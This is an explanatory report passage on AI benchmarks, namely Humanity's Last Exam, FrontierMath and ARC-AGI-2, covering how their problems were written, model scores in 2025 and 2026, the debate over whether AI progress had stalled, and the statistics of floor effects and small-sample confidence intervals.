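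Hendrycks was more cautious, saying at launch that nobody could predict how quickly models would improve. He recalled that few people had foreseen the rapid rise in scores on MATH, which he had also released. The *Nature* version, published in January 2026, no longer includes the 50% forecast. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) reports that the top score on the exam's leaderboard that month was 38.3%.

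Some researchers doubted that the exam measured anything very important. Kevin Zhou, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the *New York Times* that there is "a big gulf" between taking an exam and being a practising researcher. He said research is much less structured, so a model that could answer these questions might not be ready to help with it. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that academic tests are popular because they are easy to create and mark. He thought a better measure of progress would be how well a model could do an intern's job.

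The exam's makers largely accept this. They say a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". They banned open-ended questions because they wanted answers that experts would agree on. They also say they hope HLE will speed up the move to more open-ended tests.

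If a model could score 80% on HLE and still be of little use in research, another could score 8% and be useful, since most research doesn't involve answering obscure questions from a hundred fields without looking anything up. HLE can show that models lack some knowledge and skills that experts have, but not how much that matters in a laboratory.

Riemer and Peter, who study technology and business at the University of Sydney, take the stronger position that a professional exam works for people because the understanding they need to pass it carries over to the job, whereas an AI model's score measures only its performance on the test. This probably goes too far, because a model that can answer new questions in chemistry or linguistics has some knowledge that it could also use outside an exam. But Riemer and Peter are right that nobody can assume this knowledge will carry over to the same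 extent as in people. They also point out that the exam leans so heavily towards mathematics and science that its scores are almost no help in choosing the best model for writing or customer service.

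## What made FrontierMath hard, and how far did models get?

FrontierMath covers only mathematics. It is hard mostly because each problem usually takes a specialist hours of reasoning and calculation, whereas an HLE question can depend on a single fact that few people know. Each FrontierMath answer is one exact number or formula that is almost impossible to guess.

### The four tiers

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark on 8 November 2024. Epoch AI had developed it with more than 60 mathematicians. They included professors, winners of the Fields Medal (often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics) and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Every problem had to be new and unpublished, so that models couldn't have read the solution.

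The tiers run from contest problems to small research projects. Aravind Asok (2025), in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update*, compares Tier 1 to olympiad problems and says that Tiers 2 and 3 need specialised graduate-level knowledge. Yang-Hui He (2026), a mathematician who helped write Tier 4, compares the lower tiers in *Calabi-Yau at 50* to the Putnam, a notoriously hard undergraduate contest, "and then one level up". He describes a Tier 4 problem as one that a professional mathematician might work on or give to a collaborator, an experienced postdoctoral researcher or an exceptionally gifted graduate student. Epoch AI says these problems can take experts weeks.

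Tier 4 problems require "research-level" techniques, but the person who wrote each problem already knows the answer. As Asok points out, researchers often don't know whether a problem has a solution they can find, and many mathematicians think that knowing this in advance makes a huge difference. Most Tier 4 writers therefore didn't think of their task as producing research problems.

Epoch AI published 10 of the original 300 Tier 1 to 3 problems and 2 of the 50 Tier 4 problems as samples, and scored models on the remaining 290 and 48.

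### One exact answer

A model submits its answer as a short Python function that takes no input and has to finish within 30 seconds. The function returns an exact object, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula containing square roots, and a script checks whether it matches the known solution. Anyone who contributed a computationally heavy problem also had to supply a program that finds the answer in under an hour on ordinary hardware, so that no problem would depend on enormous computing power.

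Besiroglu and colleagues wanted the problems to be "guessproof", with less than a 1% chance of getting the answer without doing the mathematics. Before Epoch AI corrected an error in its wording, one public sample had the answer 281718171540. Yang-Hui He recalls that Tier 4 answers had to have at least 20 digits, though the written criteria also allowed symbolic answers. A program that guessed on HLE's multiple-choice questions could score almost 5% on that benchmark, but guessing on FrontierMath would score about zero, so even a few correct answers are hard to attribute to luck.

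The format also means that nobody has to read proofs, which take experts a lot of time to check. First Proof, a project that does ask for proofs, has only ten problems in each batch, He notes. FrontierMath could have hundreds because a computer marks the answers.

The drawback of checking only a final number is that a solver can get it right without the understanding a proof would show. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the first million odd numbers. The sums of the first one, two, three and four odd numbers are 1, 4, 9 and 16, so a solver might notice that these are squares and answer 1,000,000,000,000 without knowing why the pattern continues. That answer is correct, but guessing from a pattern can fail. If you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the largest number of regions you can make inside the circle is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, but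 31 for six, not 32.

When mathematicians read the models' written work on FrontierMath problems, they sometimes found that a model had reached the right answer by solving a much simpler, related problem. Asok says a student who did this in an exam would probably fail the question. Reviewers looked for such shortcuts but could only remove the ones they noticed.

Problems with numerical answers may also favour different skills from those that require proofs. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* uses the AIME, an American school contest with whole-number answers, as its example. It argues that the main idea of an AIME problem is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar ones, and that the difficulty is in calculating correctly in the time allowed. Proof-based contests and the work of mathematicians usually require other abilities. FrontierMath's upper tiers require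 much deeper knowledge than the AIME, so the comparison is loose, but both tests reward a solver who can apply a known theorem without being able to prove it.

The format also suits some fields better than others. One geometer told Asok that it was quite difficult to write interesting problems within the rules. FrontierMath scores are therefore most informative about the kinds of mathematics that lead naturally to a large number or an exact formula.

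### A Tier 4 problem, step by step

Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia, wrote one of the public Tier 4 samples. It starts with two functions, *F* and *G*. If *q* stands for e^(2πi*z*), then *F* begins

1 + *q*/(1 + *q*)² + *q*⁴/((1 + *q*)²(1 + *q*²)²) + …

and *G* is an infinite product of similar terms. *F* is one of the "mock theta functions" that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan described in a letter in 1920, a few months before he died. The problem doesn't mention this, so a solver has to recognise the function. The solver then has to do the following:

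1. **Find two primes.** The first, ℓ₁, is the smallest prime that meets several conditions. One concerns the number system that results from adding the square root of −ℓ₁ to the ordinary fractions. In some systems like this, whole numbers can break down into primes in more than one way, and the "class number" measures how far this goes. Here the class number must itself be a prime, ℓ₂, of at least 5.
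2. **Check the remainders.** The powers of ℓ₂ must leave every possible remainder except zero when divided by ℓ₁. For example, the powers of 3 do this for 7, leaving 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1.
3. **Check a curve.** The curve *Y*² = *X*³ − ℓ₁²*X* must have no points whose coordinates are both fractions or whole numbers, apart from the three obvious ones where *Y* is zero. There are infinitely many fractions, so trying them one at a time can't confirm this. The solver needs the theory of elliptic curves.
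4. **Find a limit.** As *z* approaches a certain point, *F* and *G* both grow without bound, but the combination *F* − *G* + *F*/*G* − *G*/*F* settles on a definite number, α. Ono and two colleagues published a formula for limits of this kind in 2013, which reduces the job to adding up a short list of terms.
5. **Find the equation behind α.** The solver works out the simplest polynomial equation that α satisfies, and then the size of the smallest number system that contains all of the equation's solutions. This belongs to a branch of algebra called Galois theory.
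6. **Combine the results.** The solver puts ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ into the polynomial, adds the two values, raises the sum to the power ℓ₂ − 1 and divides by the size found in step 5.

The answer is a whole number with about seventy digits. The last step turns the earlier work into one number that a computer can check, though the step itself has little mathematical interest. A mistake such as choosing the wrong prime would almost certainly change the answer.

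Yang-Hui He writes that even mathematicians can't understand the question unless they are experts in this part of number theory. Language models have an advantage here because their training data is so broad. In Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, Ono says he thinks AI can match any question he could ask to a particular area of mathematics. But a model that recognises the area still has to get every later step right to solve a problem like this one.

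### How mathematicians wrote Tier 4

Epoch AI first offered mathematicians money for individual problems. According to Asok, many didn't know who the offer came from and doubted it was real, while others weren't interested in the pay. To speed things up, Epoch AI invited about thirty mathematicians to its offices in Berkeley, California, on 17 and 18 May 2025. They worked in five groups: number theory, analysis, algebraic geometry, topology and geometry, and combinatorics. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* lists a judge for each field, including Ono for number theory and Igor Pak for combinatorics. Epoch AI expected each participant to bring a problem that tested mastery of a technique from their own research.

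Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* called the meeting "clandestine". Asok disputes this because Epoch AI had advertised the meeting on social media and the non-disclosure agreement covered only the problems. Participants discussed the problems on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, because the organisers worried that text in ordinary emails could end up in a model's training data.

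Most participants had written a problem before they arrived, but few knew what a model would find difficult. They spent much of the first day trying their problems on o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released in April. Asok reports that it was good at finding relevant papers and applying standard methods. In combinatorics, though, it got stuck on problems that needed several steps and some ingenuity, even when participants gave it the right literature or the correct first steps. The geometers saw no sign of geometric reasoning. For example, models couldn't draw a simple knot diagram and then manipulate it. In algebraic geometry, models could respond differently to the same problem when it was stated in algebraic instead of geometric language, although specialists switch between the two fairly easily.

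Some participants were much more impressed. Ono told Scientific American that he gave o4-mini a problem that experts would recognise as an open question, "a good Ph.D.-level problem". He watched it search the literature, try a simpler version and reach a correct answer in about ten minutes. "I've never seen that kind of reasoning before in models," he said. Yang-Hui He told the magazine that the model was doing what "a very, very good graduate student" would do. In the Financial Times article *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?* (2025), he described "a general feeling of awe".

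Asok gives reasons to be careful with such stories. Mathematicians tend to trust a confident solution that uses the right technical terms, and many such solutions fail when someone checks the details. Stories about the model's successes also passed from group to group, which may have made the successes seem more common than they were. Asok doesn't say that Ono was wrong about his own problem, but one striking success is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed.

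The organisers told participants to aim for problems that even future models would find hard. Scientific American reports that the group found ten questions that o4-mini couldn't answer, so most of Tier 4's 50 problems probably came from outside the weekend. It also reports that mathematicians earned $7,500 for each problem o4-mini couldn't solve. Like HLE's adversarial filtering, these payments encouraged them to write problems that one particular model would fail. The filter can't have been perfect, since o4-mini later solved some of Tier 4.

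### What mathematicians expected

Fields medallists Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers looked at some of the harder problems before FrontierMath launched in 2024. Gowers said they "all looked like things I had no idea how to solve". Tao thought that, in the near term, solving them without an expert in the field would basically take someone like a graduate student in a related area, perhaps working with AI and algebra software. Besiroglu and colleagues quoted both in the launch announcement.

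By July 2025, Tao had predicted that the problems would "resist AIs for several years". Pak thought that some "will be solved within 5, 10 years" but that AI might not solve others for 50. Wolf (2025) quotes both forecasts in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* and credits them to Epoch AI. According to Wolf, Tao's forecast was about Tier 3, so it should not be read as a prediction about Tier 4.

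Epoch AI also asked mathematicians when AI would be able to do research by itself. Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, guessed that AI would overtake people in about ten years. Tao didn't expect it to do research unaided within three or four years, because he thought people would first need a lot of experience working with AI. He also said that the models of the time were very bad at learning from a failed attempt and changing their approach. Mathematicians mostly publish their finished proofs, so models are trained on few examples of how people recover from mistakes.

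Expectations for models' scores on the first version of FrontierMath were low. Yang-Hui He recalls a feeling at the launch that the benchmark would be safe for years and that models wouldn't get above 5%. In an online discussion, a user of Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, wrote that "even 2% is very impressive here" if the sample problems were typical (*Zulip Chat Archive*, 2024).

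### Scores up to August 2025

At launch, none of the six models that Epoch AI tested solved more than 2% of the problems, even though they had plenty of time to think and could write and run programs. By August 2025, GPT-5 solved about a quarter of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3. The GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent scores below come from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025).

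| Date | Model | Score on Tiers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview | under 2% (first version of the set) |
| April 2025 | o3 | about 10% |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | around 20% |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | 27% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (medium) | 25% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 27% |

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports the o3 score and OpenAI's earlier claim of more than 25% for a pre-release version. The o4-mini score is from Scientific American. GPT-5 (medium) reached 29% when Epoch AI gave it a larger token budget.

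A score of 25% on 290 problems has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the last three scores in the table are too close to rank. ChatGPT Agent also had the advantage of web search. The rise since launch is far too large to be chance, but Epoch AI had added problems in the meantime, and OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to many of them.

The rise in scores disproved the idea that models would stay below 5%, but not Tao's forecast about Tier 3. Epoch AI found that models solved more problems in the lower tiers, so the overall score can rise a lot while most of Tier 3 remains unsolved. A score of 25% also doesn't mean a model could do a quarter of a mathematician's research.

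When Tier 4 was announced in July 2025, the best score was 6.25%, by o4-mini at its high setting, according to *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a Manifold prediction-market question that opened the same day. Epoch AI scored models on 48 problems, so o4-mini solved three. Wolf reports that most leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1, scored zero.

Some accounts put the best launch score at about 5%, but no model can score 5% on 48 problems, because two correct answers make 4.2% and three make 6.25%. The 5% figure may be loose rounding, or it may come from the corrected version that Epoch AI released in 2026, in which two correct answers out of 41 scored problems make 4.9%.

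Grok 4, also released in July, solved one problem, or 2%. Network errors and timeouts affected eight of its 48 attempts, and Epoch AI generally had to count these as wrong, so the model might have done better on a reliable connection.

The Tier 4 scores are too close together to rank the models. A model that could solve 6% of such problems would have about a one in twenty chance of scoring zero on a set of 48. But guessing almost never works, so o4-mini's three correct answers are good evidence that it could get some of these problems right, by sound reasoning or by a shortcut the reviewers missed.

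According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, the model scored 22% on the corrected 2026 version of Tier 4, so this score can't be compared directly with those from July 2025.

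## How did skeptics use these scores to argue that progress had stalled?

People who said in 2025 that AI progress had stalled could mean at least three things. Some meant that models' scores had stopped rising, or were rising much more slowly. Some meant that models lacked a kind of ability that scaling (training larger models on more data with more computing power) would never give them. Others meant that better scores weren't making models more useful. Someone can believe any one of these without the others, and people who made the complaint about usefulness accepted that scores were rising.

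Skeptics relied on the three new benchmarks less than the low scores might suggest. Of the three, they mostly cited ARC-AGI-2, occasionally HLE, and hardly ever FrontierMath.

### The claim that scores had stopped rising

Skeptics made this claim most loudly in the days after GPT-5's release. François Fleuret, a researcher at Meta, said "We are seeing the plateau", and Marcus said that AI had reached "a point of diminishing returns". Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes both. Journalists tended to make the weaker claim that progress had slowed. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), for example, describes a shift "from giant leaps to incremental gains".

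New Scientist's headline also said progress seemed to be slowing down. When Obsolete asked the reporter, Alex Wilkins, which benchmarks he had in mind, he named MMLU and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. So one of the most direct claims about scores relied on old tests that were nearly saturated. MMLU scores rose from 44% for GPT-3 to 86% for GPT-4, and GPT-5 added only a few points. HumanEval scores rose from 0% to 67% to 93.4% across the same three models.

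Obsolete replied that a model scoring 67% can't gain another 67 points. The HumanEval scores don't show a slowdown if you count the share of failures each model eliminated instead of the points it gained. GPT-4 eliminated 67% of GPT-3's failures, and GPT-5 eliminated 80% of GPT-4's. Neither way of counting is obviously right, but a slowdown that appears in only one of them is weak evidence that progress has stalled.

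*GPT-5: has AI just plateaued?*, published by The Conversation on 11 August 2025, lists GPT-5's HLE score among the model's limitations. It says GPT-5 couldn't get above 42%, slightly below the 44% reported for Grok 4. The 42% is much higher than the 25.3% that HLE's makers measured, probably because it comes from a stronger version of the model with tools such as web search. Either figure is well above the best scores in January, which were below 10%, so HLE is poor evidence for a plateau. The article's main argument is about GPT-5's design, which uses a "router" to decide which of several models should answer a question. The article suggests this may be an admission that language models can't get much closer to AGI.

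FrontierMath didn't suit the skeptics' argument, because GPT-5 did well on it. Two days after the release, AI World's *GPT-5 leads in key math reasoning benchmarks* (2025) reported that the model led in mathematics, according to Epoch AI's data. A skeptic could still have pointed to the zero scores on Tier 4, but neither The Conversation's article nor Marcus's two posts that week mention them.

### GPT-5 against Grok 4

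Marcus made the best-known argument from one of the new tests, ARC-AGI-2. On the day GPT-5 launched, he complained that OpenAI had left the test out of its livestream, which made the event look "like marketing rather than science". In a longer post on 9 August, *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, he called GPT-5 "barely better" than Grok 4 overall and "actually worse" on ARC-AGI-2.

He was right about the scores, but whether AI capability had stopped rising depends on the best score from any model, not on whether each new model beats it. Grok 4 had set the record only a month earlier, and one month without a new record is far too short to count as a plateau.

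The comparison worked as an argument for a plateau only because xAI released Grok 4 before OpenAI released GPT-5. If the order had been reversed, with the same scores, the best result would have risen from Claude Opus 4's 8.6% to GPT-5's 9.9% and then to Grok 4's 16%, which would have looked like steady progress.

GPT-5 also came out ahead on other tests. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5 set a new record on this measure. tdko, an online commentator, listed METR's estimates at the time as 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3.

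The ARC-AGI-2 result is better evidence for Marcus's other claim, that OpenAI no longer had a clear technical lead. That matters a lot to OpenAI's investors, but it doesn't show that progress had stalled, because a company can lose its lead when its rivals improve quickly. Daniel Eth, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025), expected that if another company soon beat GPT-5, people might stop talking about AI hitting a wall and start saying that OpenAI had lost "the Mandate of Heaven".

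### What the rest of Marcus's case rested on

Marcus's post of 9 August mentions ARC-AGI-2 only three times, each in passing, and most of his argument does not depend on those mentions.

Much of that argument consists of examples of GPT-5 failing. Marcus reports that it still had trouble following the rules of chess, and that a Tufts University professor saw it get lost while discussing a simple chess problem. It also did badly at generating images in which an object's parts had to fit together correctly. Some people objected that GPT-5 was using an older model to make its images, but Marcus thought this was a poor excuse for a system OpenAI had promoted so heavily. He also cited other people's examples of mistakes in basic reading and summarising.

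Marcus gave the most weight to an Arizona State University study of distribution shift, which occurs when a model is given problems unlike those it was trained on. The study described models' step-by-step reasoning as "a brittle mirage" that disappears in such cases. He had reported a similar weakness in the neural networks of 1998, and he thought it explained why so many companies had failed to build the model people expected GPT-5 to be.

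This argument is about a missing ability. In the same post, Marcus allows that GPT-5 "may be a moderate quantitative improvement", and on launch day he had noted "good progress on many fronts". He defines hitting a wall as "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." By that definition, AI can hit a wall while most benchmark scores keep rising. Many readers probably took the phrase to mean something stronger.

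The examples show that GPT-5 made mistakes most people wouldn't expect from an expert, but Marcus doesn't say how often it or earlier models made them. The examples therefore can't show whether GPT-5 was stuck on these tasks or improving slowly. ARC-AGI-2 would have been useful because it tests whether a model can work out an unfamiliar rule, which is close to what Marcus thinks language models can't do. But he used the score only to rank GPT-5 against its competitors.

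### ARC Prize and the need for new ideas

ARC Prize argued more directly from its own results that the models lacked an ability. After testing the main reasoning models in June 2025, it reported "common and complete failure on ARC-AGI-2" and concluded, "We can now very confidently say: we still need new ideas for AGI!"

The foundation had already concluded that new ideas were needed before it released ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize (2025) put "New ideas still needed" at the top of a post on 8 January, a few weeks after o3's preview had done so well on the old test. When it launched the new test in March, it headed a chart "Scale is Not Enough". The June results therefore fitted a view the foundation already held. It also ran a contest with $1 million in prizes to encourage new ideas, and the June post ends by inviting people to enter. That doesn't make the conclusion wrong, but it is a reason to look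 closely at the evidence.

The skeptics' strongest evidence was that ARC-AGI-1 scores had stayed low for years despite the huge scale-up of base models that Chollet and colleagues describe. This is good evidence against relying on pretraining alone, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. By June 2025, however, ARC Prize was arguing against a newer idea, that giving models more computing power while they answer would be enough to reach AGI. Reasoning models were less than a year old, so there was no comparable multi-year record of that kind of scaling failing.

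What counts as a new idea is also unclear. ARC Prize treats the reasoning in o3 as one. It thought the most promising approaches combined neural networks with program synthesis, in which a system builds a short program that fits a few examples, and it put o3 in this category. If a later model did well on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize could credit a new idea while an AI company credited scaling, and both might be describing the same training method. The claim would have been easier to test if ARC Prize had specified in advance which changes it would count as mere scaling.

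Anyone who cited low scores on ARC Prize's benchmarks as proof of a plateau went further than the foundation, which never said that progress had stopped. At the launch of ARC-AGI-2, it described o3's preview as having gone "from 'zero to one'" in fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. In its review of the year's contest, ARC Prize (2025) called reasoning systems "on par with the invention of LLMs" (large language models) but repeated that AGI needed new ideas.

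The foundation's view of its tests does favour skeptics in one respect, because it treats a low score as strong evidence against a model but a high score as only weak evidence for it. In a comment reposted by Willison, Chollet wrote that failing ARC-AGI-1 shows "a near-total inability to adapt", whereas passing it reveals little about how intelligent a system is. ARC Prize also told Scientific American, in *AI's Achilles Heel*, that the test doesn't measure AGI, because all the learning happens within one narrow kind of task. There is some sense in weighing scores this way, since failing at something easy can be more revealing than succeeding at it.

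### The claim that better scores didn't make models more useful

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argued in The New Yorker in August 2025 that progress had stalled. He summarises the article on his website in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He argues that GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved so much because their developers made them larger and pretrained them on more text. In his view, the same approach brought smaller gains after GPT-4, so from about autumn 2024 companies turned to post-training, which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of task. He compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up.

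On this account, models such as o1 and o3-mini made well-publicised gains on specific benchmarks without the large practical improvements of earlier years. Marcus told Newport that he didn't hear many companies describe 2025 models as much more useful than 2024 ones, "even though the 2025 models perform better on benchmarks". Newport's summary doesn't name ARC-AGI-2, HLE or FrontierMath, and their low scores wouldn't have helped him because he was arguing that rising scores meant little.

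The argument that benchmarks are a poor guide to usefulness fits badly with the claim that scores had stopped rising. If it is right, GPT-5's low score on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't reveal much about its usefulness either. Marcus used that score against GPT-5 in one place and played down higher scores in another. He could defend this by saying that failure on an easy puzzle shows a real gap, while success on a test that developers have trained for may not show real skill. That is reasonable, but he would need to explain why developers weren't training for ARC-AGI-2 as well.

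By late August, the different complaints had largely merged in public discussion. In an interview with Newport carried by NSPR (2025), the presenter began by reading an introduction written by ChatGPT, which included the question "have we hit a ceiling?" He then mentioned disappointment with GPT-5, a sceptical MIT report on AI in the workplace and a dip in technology shares, none of which was a benchmark score.

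METR provided some better evidence about usefulness. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* reports METR's finding that AI agents in early 2025 often wrote working code that programmers couldn't use as it stood, because of problems such as poor formatting or missing tests. This suggests that coding benchmarks overstated how useful models were. It doesn't show that the 2025 models were no more useful than those of 2024. Testing that would require giving both the same work.

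In *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*, Peter Wildeford (2025), who forecasts AI progress, accepted part of the criticism. He noted that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks with answers that are easy to check, and that current training methods help most on those tasks. But he also pointed to revenue. At the start of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI projected combined annualised revenue of about $17 billion by the end of the year, and by August Wildeford was forecasting $32 billion. Revenue can grow because more people try a product, so it is only indirect evidence that the product has improved, though it suggests that customers saw some benefit.

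### What critics of the plateau claim replied

Obsolete argued that people were wrong to judge GPT-5 against rivals only a few months old, when they had judged GPT-4 against much older models. OpenAI had also released several models between the two, including o1 and o3, so people had already seen much of the improvement before GPT-5 arrived. On SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of the problems in late 2023, and GPT-5 solved 65%.

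According to Epoch AI, METR's time horizon grew 36-fold in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It therefore doubled every 6.6 months in the first period and every 6.2 months in the second, so the pace was about the same. The horizons mostly concern software tasks, so progress may still have slowed in other kinds of work. Epoch AI later combined many benchmarks into one index and found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that.

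Others replied that GPT-5 wasn't a test of scaling. Rohan Pandey, who had worked on the model at OpenAI, said that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had used roughly 100 times more computing power for pretraining than the one before, but that GPT-5 had not. A writer at Transformer, who had at first called GPT-5 "surprisingly incremental", saw this as a reason to reconsider. Altman said that OpenAI could have made another giant model but had too few chips to serve it to everyone who would want it.

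Pandey's point undercuts Fleuret's conclusion, because a model that wasn't scaled up can't show whether scaling still works. Newport said companies had stopped making models so much larger because the returns were falling. Wildeford, who disagreed with the skeptics about the overall pace of progress, thought this was possible too. GPT-4.5 had been much larger than its predecessors and had disappointed people, and he suspected that GPT-5 was built on something smaller.

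Wildeford's main reply was that GPT-5 was about as good as past trends predicted. He had forecast a METR time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and the result was 2 hours 17 minutes. He acknowledged that GPT-5 hadn't beaten Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, but its gain on FrontierMath was in line with the trend. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) similarly took the year's progress on software tasks as evidence against the idea that AI progress had leveled off shortly after GPT-4.

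The same results did count against forecasts that progress would speed up dramatically. Wildeford thought GPT-5 ruled out the very rapid gains some had hoped for after o3's preview. tdko considered METR's result strong evidence against one of the forecasting models behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply. Under that model, AI systems would complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2025, but GPT-5 reached that success rate only on 25-minute tasks. Marcus therefore had good reason to write that "AGI 2027" looked more remote, though his comparison with Grok 4 didn't show that progress had stopped.

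## Can a score near zero show that progress has stopped?

A model can improve a great deal while its score on a very hard test barely changes. This is called a floor effect, and it happens when all scores are so close to zero that the test can't show real differences in ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of OpenAI's original GPT and its much more capable successor, GPT-2. Both would score 0% on FrontierMath, so that test alone would show no progress between them.

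### How steady progress can look flat

A simple formula shows how this happens. Give each model a number for its ability and each test a number for its difficulty, and suppose that

score = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

where exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The graph of this formula is a logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the test's difficulty. Well below that point the curve is almost flat just above 0%, and well above it the curve is almost flat just below 100%.

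Suppose that the best model's ability starts at 0 and rises by one unit each period. The table shows its scores on a test of difficulty 5 and a test of difficulty 1.

| Ability | Score on the hard test (difficulty 5) | Score on the easy test (difficulty 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 26.9% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 26.9% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 98.2% |

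Ability rose at the same rate throughout the five periods, but its effect on scores depended on the test. The first unit of progress added about one point on the hard test and 23 on the easy test, while the fifth added 23 on the hard test and about three on the easy test. Hard-test scores below 5% after two periods therefore didn't show that models were stuck, and the smaller gains on the easy test by the fifth period didn't show that progress was levelling off.

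The slope of the curve is score × (1 − score). A small gain in ability therefore raises a score of 50% about 25 times as much as it raises a score of 1%.

When scores are near zero, the ratio between two scores is more informative than the difference in points, because each unit of ability multiplies a very low score by about 2.7. But small tests can't measure such ratios. On a test of 48 equally hard problems, a model with a true success rate of 0.7% would solve none of them about 72% of the time. A model with one more unit of ability would solve none about 42% of the time.

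However, if ability had stayed at 0, scores on the hard test would have remained at about 0.7%, and for the first period or two a tester would have had trouble telling that apart from steady growth. A few scores near zero are therefore equally weak evidence of a stall and of hidden progress.

### The same models on an easier test

ARC Prize ran the same models on both versions of its puzzles, which makes the floor effect easy to see. These are the semi-private scores that Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025:

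| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium) | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o4-mini (medium) | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| o3-mini (high) | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| o1-pro (low) | 23.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |

o3 led Claude 3.7 by 32 points on the old test and by two on the new one. It had also beaten o3-mini by 18 points on the old test, but the two were level on the new one.

The logistic formula can also be inverted to convert a score into the gap between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty, ln(score/(1 − score)). By this measure, o3 was about 1.4 units ahead of Claude 3.7 on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.2 units ahead on ARC-AGI-2. Its 32-point lead on the first benchmark and two-point lead on the second could therefore reflect roughly the same difference in ability. However, the 1.2 figure is very uncertain because Claude 3.7's score of 0.9% on 120 tasks amounts to only about one correct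 answer. One more would have cut the figure by about half.

This comparison may wrongly assume that both tests measure the same ability. ARC Prize designed the new puzzles around things that models did badly, such as combining several rules. If that is a separate skill, models could have improved on ARC-AGI-1 without getting any better at it. Scores of 1% and 3% can't rule this out. To check, ARC Prize would have needed puzzles of the new kind that were easy enough for models to score perhaps 20% or 30%, so that it could see whether newer models did better.

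Contest mathematics comes closer to this, because its problems span many levels of difficulty. Epoch AI sorted problems from American and international school contests held in 2025 by difficulty. Several models scored above 95% at each level from 2 to 5. At level 6, GPT-5 had the best score, 69%. At level 9, no model had solved either of the two problems. Epoch AI also gave Google's Deep Think ten tries at a level 9 problem from 2024, and it failed every time. Three problems is a very small sample, but on these results, a tester who used only the hardest level could not distinguish GPT-5 from a model that can't do contest mathematics at all.

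### How much chance can explain

FrontierMath's upper tier, Tier 4, was limited by its small size as well as by the floor. When it came out, the best model solved three of its 48 problems, or 6.25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 17%. The method used to calculate this interval should capture the true success rate on similar problems about 95% of the time. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48, with an interval of about 6% to 25%.

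The two ranges overlap so much that even this doubling could be due to chance. If two models could each solve about 9% of such problems, and their results were independent, their scores would differ by three or more problems in over a third of comparisons. Chance can also hide a real improvement. A model with a true success rate of 12.5%, twice the best launch score, would still solve three or fewer of the 48 problems about 13% of the time.

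These ranges are Wilson intervals, which work better on small tests than the usual method of taking the score plus or minus about two standard errors. For three out of 48, the usual method gives a range that starts below zero, which is impossible for a score. For zero out of 48, it gives a range with no width, whereas the Wilson interval goes up to about 7%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests to see how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals, which are based on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained it only 92.5% of the time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports a larger shortfall in simulations with 50 questions, where intervals based on the standard error contained the true value 88% of the time and Wilson intervals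 95%.

In Epoch AI's Tier 4 results, GPT-5 Pro set a record by solving one more problem than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but Epoch AI described the lead as "not statistically significant". Results can also vary between runs of the same model. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of its two runs, but only four were the same.

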